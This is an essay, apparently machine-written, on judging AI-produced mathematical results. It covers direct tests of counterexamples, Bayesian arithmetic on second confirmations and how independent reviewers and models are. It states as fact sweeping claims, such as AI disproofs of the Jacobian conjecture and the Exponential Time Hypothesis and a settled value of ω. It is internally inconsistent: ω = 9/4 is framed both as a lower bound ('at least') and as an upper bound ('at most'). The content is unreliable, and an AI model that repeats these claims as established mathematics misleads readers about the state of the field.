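Readers didn't need a ratio for the Jacobian counterexample because they could test the formula itself. The conjecture is about functions built from polynomials that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. One example sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Sending (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses the function. The conjecture was that a reverse formula built from polynomials exists whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

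To test a proposed counterexample, a reader calculates the determinant and confirms that it is constant. The reader then checks that two different points give the same output, which shows that no formula could recover the input. This test doesn't depend on whether Alpöge and Fable found the function through deep insight, a lucky guess or a faulty argument.

*New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) describes another object that people can test directly, a grid of plus and minus signs that Alpöge and colleagues found with Claude. In a grid of this type, called a Hadamard matrix, any two rows match in exactly half their places. This one has 668 rows, so a program has to check that each of the 222,778 pairs of rows matches in 334 places. An ordinary computer can do this very quickly.

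The same applies to an explicit formula for multiplying matrices of a fixed size. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. A Lean community member checked the formula by expanding it and comparing the result with the standard product.

Calling a result a counterexample doesn't guarantee that such a test exists. No single drawing of points could refute Erdős's conjecture, because it concerns growth as n increases without limit. With ε at 10⁻³⁸, the factor n^ε reaches 2 only when n is 2^(10³⁸). An explicit algorithm may also be only partly testable. People can check a 3-SAT method's answers on small puzzles, but this doesn't show how fast it is on enormous ones. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods of the type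 Anthropic's model found gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

| Conclusion | What a reader can test directly | What depends on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8,051 = 83 × 97 | The multiplication | Nothing |
| The Jacobian conjecture is false | The determinant and two outputs | Nothing |
| 48 multiplications are enough for 4-by-4 complex matrices | The expanded formula | Nothing |
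| 3-SAT has a faster method | Answers to small puzzles | The speed on large puzzles |
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | Small parts of the construction | The growth in the number of pairs |
| ω is at least 9/4 | Whether a proposed faster algorithm works | That no such algorithm exists |

Proofs that something is impossible are the hardest to test, because there is no object to examine. Direct tests can conclusively refute them but not confirm them. An algorithm that multiplied any two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with 2 million multiplications would refute the stated minimum, but a thousand failed attempts to find one would not prove it.

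### How much a second confirmation adds

A direct test, where possible, is usually the best confirmation. Otherwise a judge has to look for other support and ask whether it could share the original mistake. With a prior of 5 per cent, one pass from the check, which true claims pass nine times as often as false ones, raised the probability that the claim is true to 32 per cent. A second, fully independent pass would raise it to 81 per cent. But if half of the false claims that pass the first check have a fault that the second check always misses, and the second check also misses one in ten of the rest, two passes raise the probability to only 44 per cent.

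A second proof by a different method is the next best confirmation. OpenAI's October proof that ω is at most 9/4 was non-constructive. It showed that fast algorithms must exist but did not build one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which such an algorithm would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* proves the same bound with an explicit algorithm and a self-contained argument.

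In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) replaced the main tool in OpenAI's proof but kept the proof's identities for multiplying polynomials. Their proof would have survived a mistake in the original tool, but a mistake in the identities would have ruined both proofs. All these researchers also knew from the start what answer to expect, which makes it easier to overlook a mistake that leads to it.

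A stronger theorem by someone else can be equally good evidence if its method is new, but it often builds on the first result. The mathematician Will Sawin improved the model's unit distance construction from n^(1+ε) to about n^1.014. His improvement uses the original approach, so a basic error in that approach could have affected both results. But Sawin had to understand the construction well enough to change it. His result also has a much larger margin, and a slightly careless estimate would be less likely to wipe out an advantage of 0.014 in the exponent than one of 10⁻³⁸.

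Agreement between different companies' models also provides some independent evidence. An Anthropic model also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* (2026) reports that the two companies separately presented proofs on VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. The models have probably learnt from much of the same mathematical literature, so they could share a misconception, but they are less likely to make the same accidental mistake.

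Running the same model again adds the least support for an unexpected conclusion. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* describes a November study in which a related model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the unit distance result in eight attempts. This is useful evidence of what such models can do, but weaker evidence that the theorem is true, because related models may repeat the same mistake and a model tested after publication may have learnt from the first proof.

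Human reviewers can also be less independent than they appear. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI consulted one mathematician to verify the unit distance proof and asked another for commentary. The company's own mathematical advisers later warned against giving chosen people priority access to results, for reasons that included biased selection and borrowed reputation, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. A chosen expert can still check a proof very well, but agreement among five experts who had all seen the company's explanation would be weaker evidence than agreement among five who had worked alone.

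### When the conclusion is the expected one

An expected conclusion creates the opposite danger, because readers may stop checking too soon. In the first table, a weak check raised someone's confidence in the conclusion from 95 to 99.4 per cent. That level of confidence may be reasonable for the conclusion, but it is too high for the proof.

Suppose a checker with GPT-5.5's error rates reviews 1,000 written proofs of expected conclusions, where 950 of the conclusions are true and half the proofs are valid. It passes 395 valid proofs and 135 invalid ones. About 97 per cent of the conclusions that pass are true, because most of the invalid proofs also reach true conclusions. But about a quarter of the proofs that pass are invalid, so relying on a lemma from one of them is much riskier than relying on its conclusion.

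Zhi-Wei Sun's preprint shows that an expected conclusion can also be false. A judge who thought ω = 2 was 60 per cent likely, and who gave the written proof a likelihood ratio of three, would have been 82 per cent confident of it in September. Two months later, the Lean proof showed that ω = 9/4.

Dana Moshkovitz's work on the Unique Games Conjecture is a better model. The conjecture is that certain systems of equations are very hard to solve even approximately. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) writes that she never doubted it, although many of her colleagues did. OpenAI's proof in October came with a Lean version and reached the conclusion she expected, but she still spent weeks working through it. On first reading, she objected that the proof cited earlier work without explaining how it avoided known impossibility results. By the end of the month, she could explain the main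 new construction to other specialists.

Readers with different expectations are also less likely to overlook the same flaw. The group reviewing the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis includes Williams, who had doubted the hypothesis, as well as Paturi and Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it. According to Enter.co, all three wrote that their involvement should not be taken as certification.
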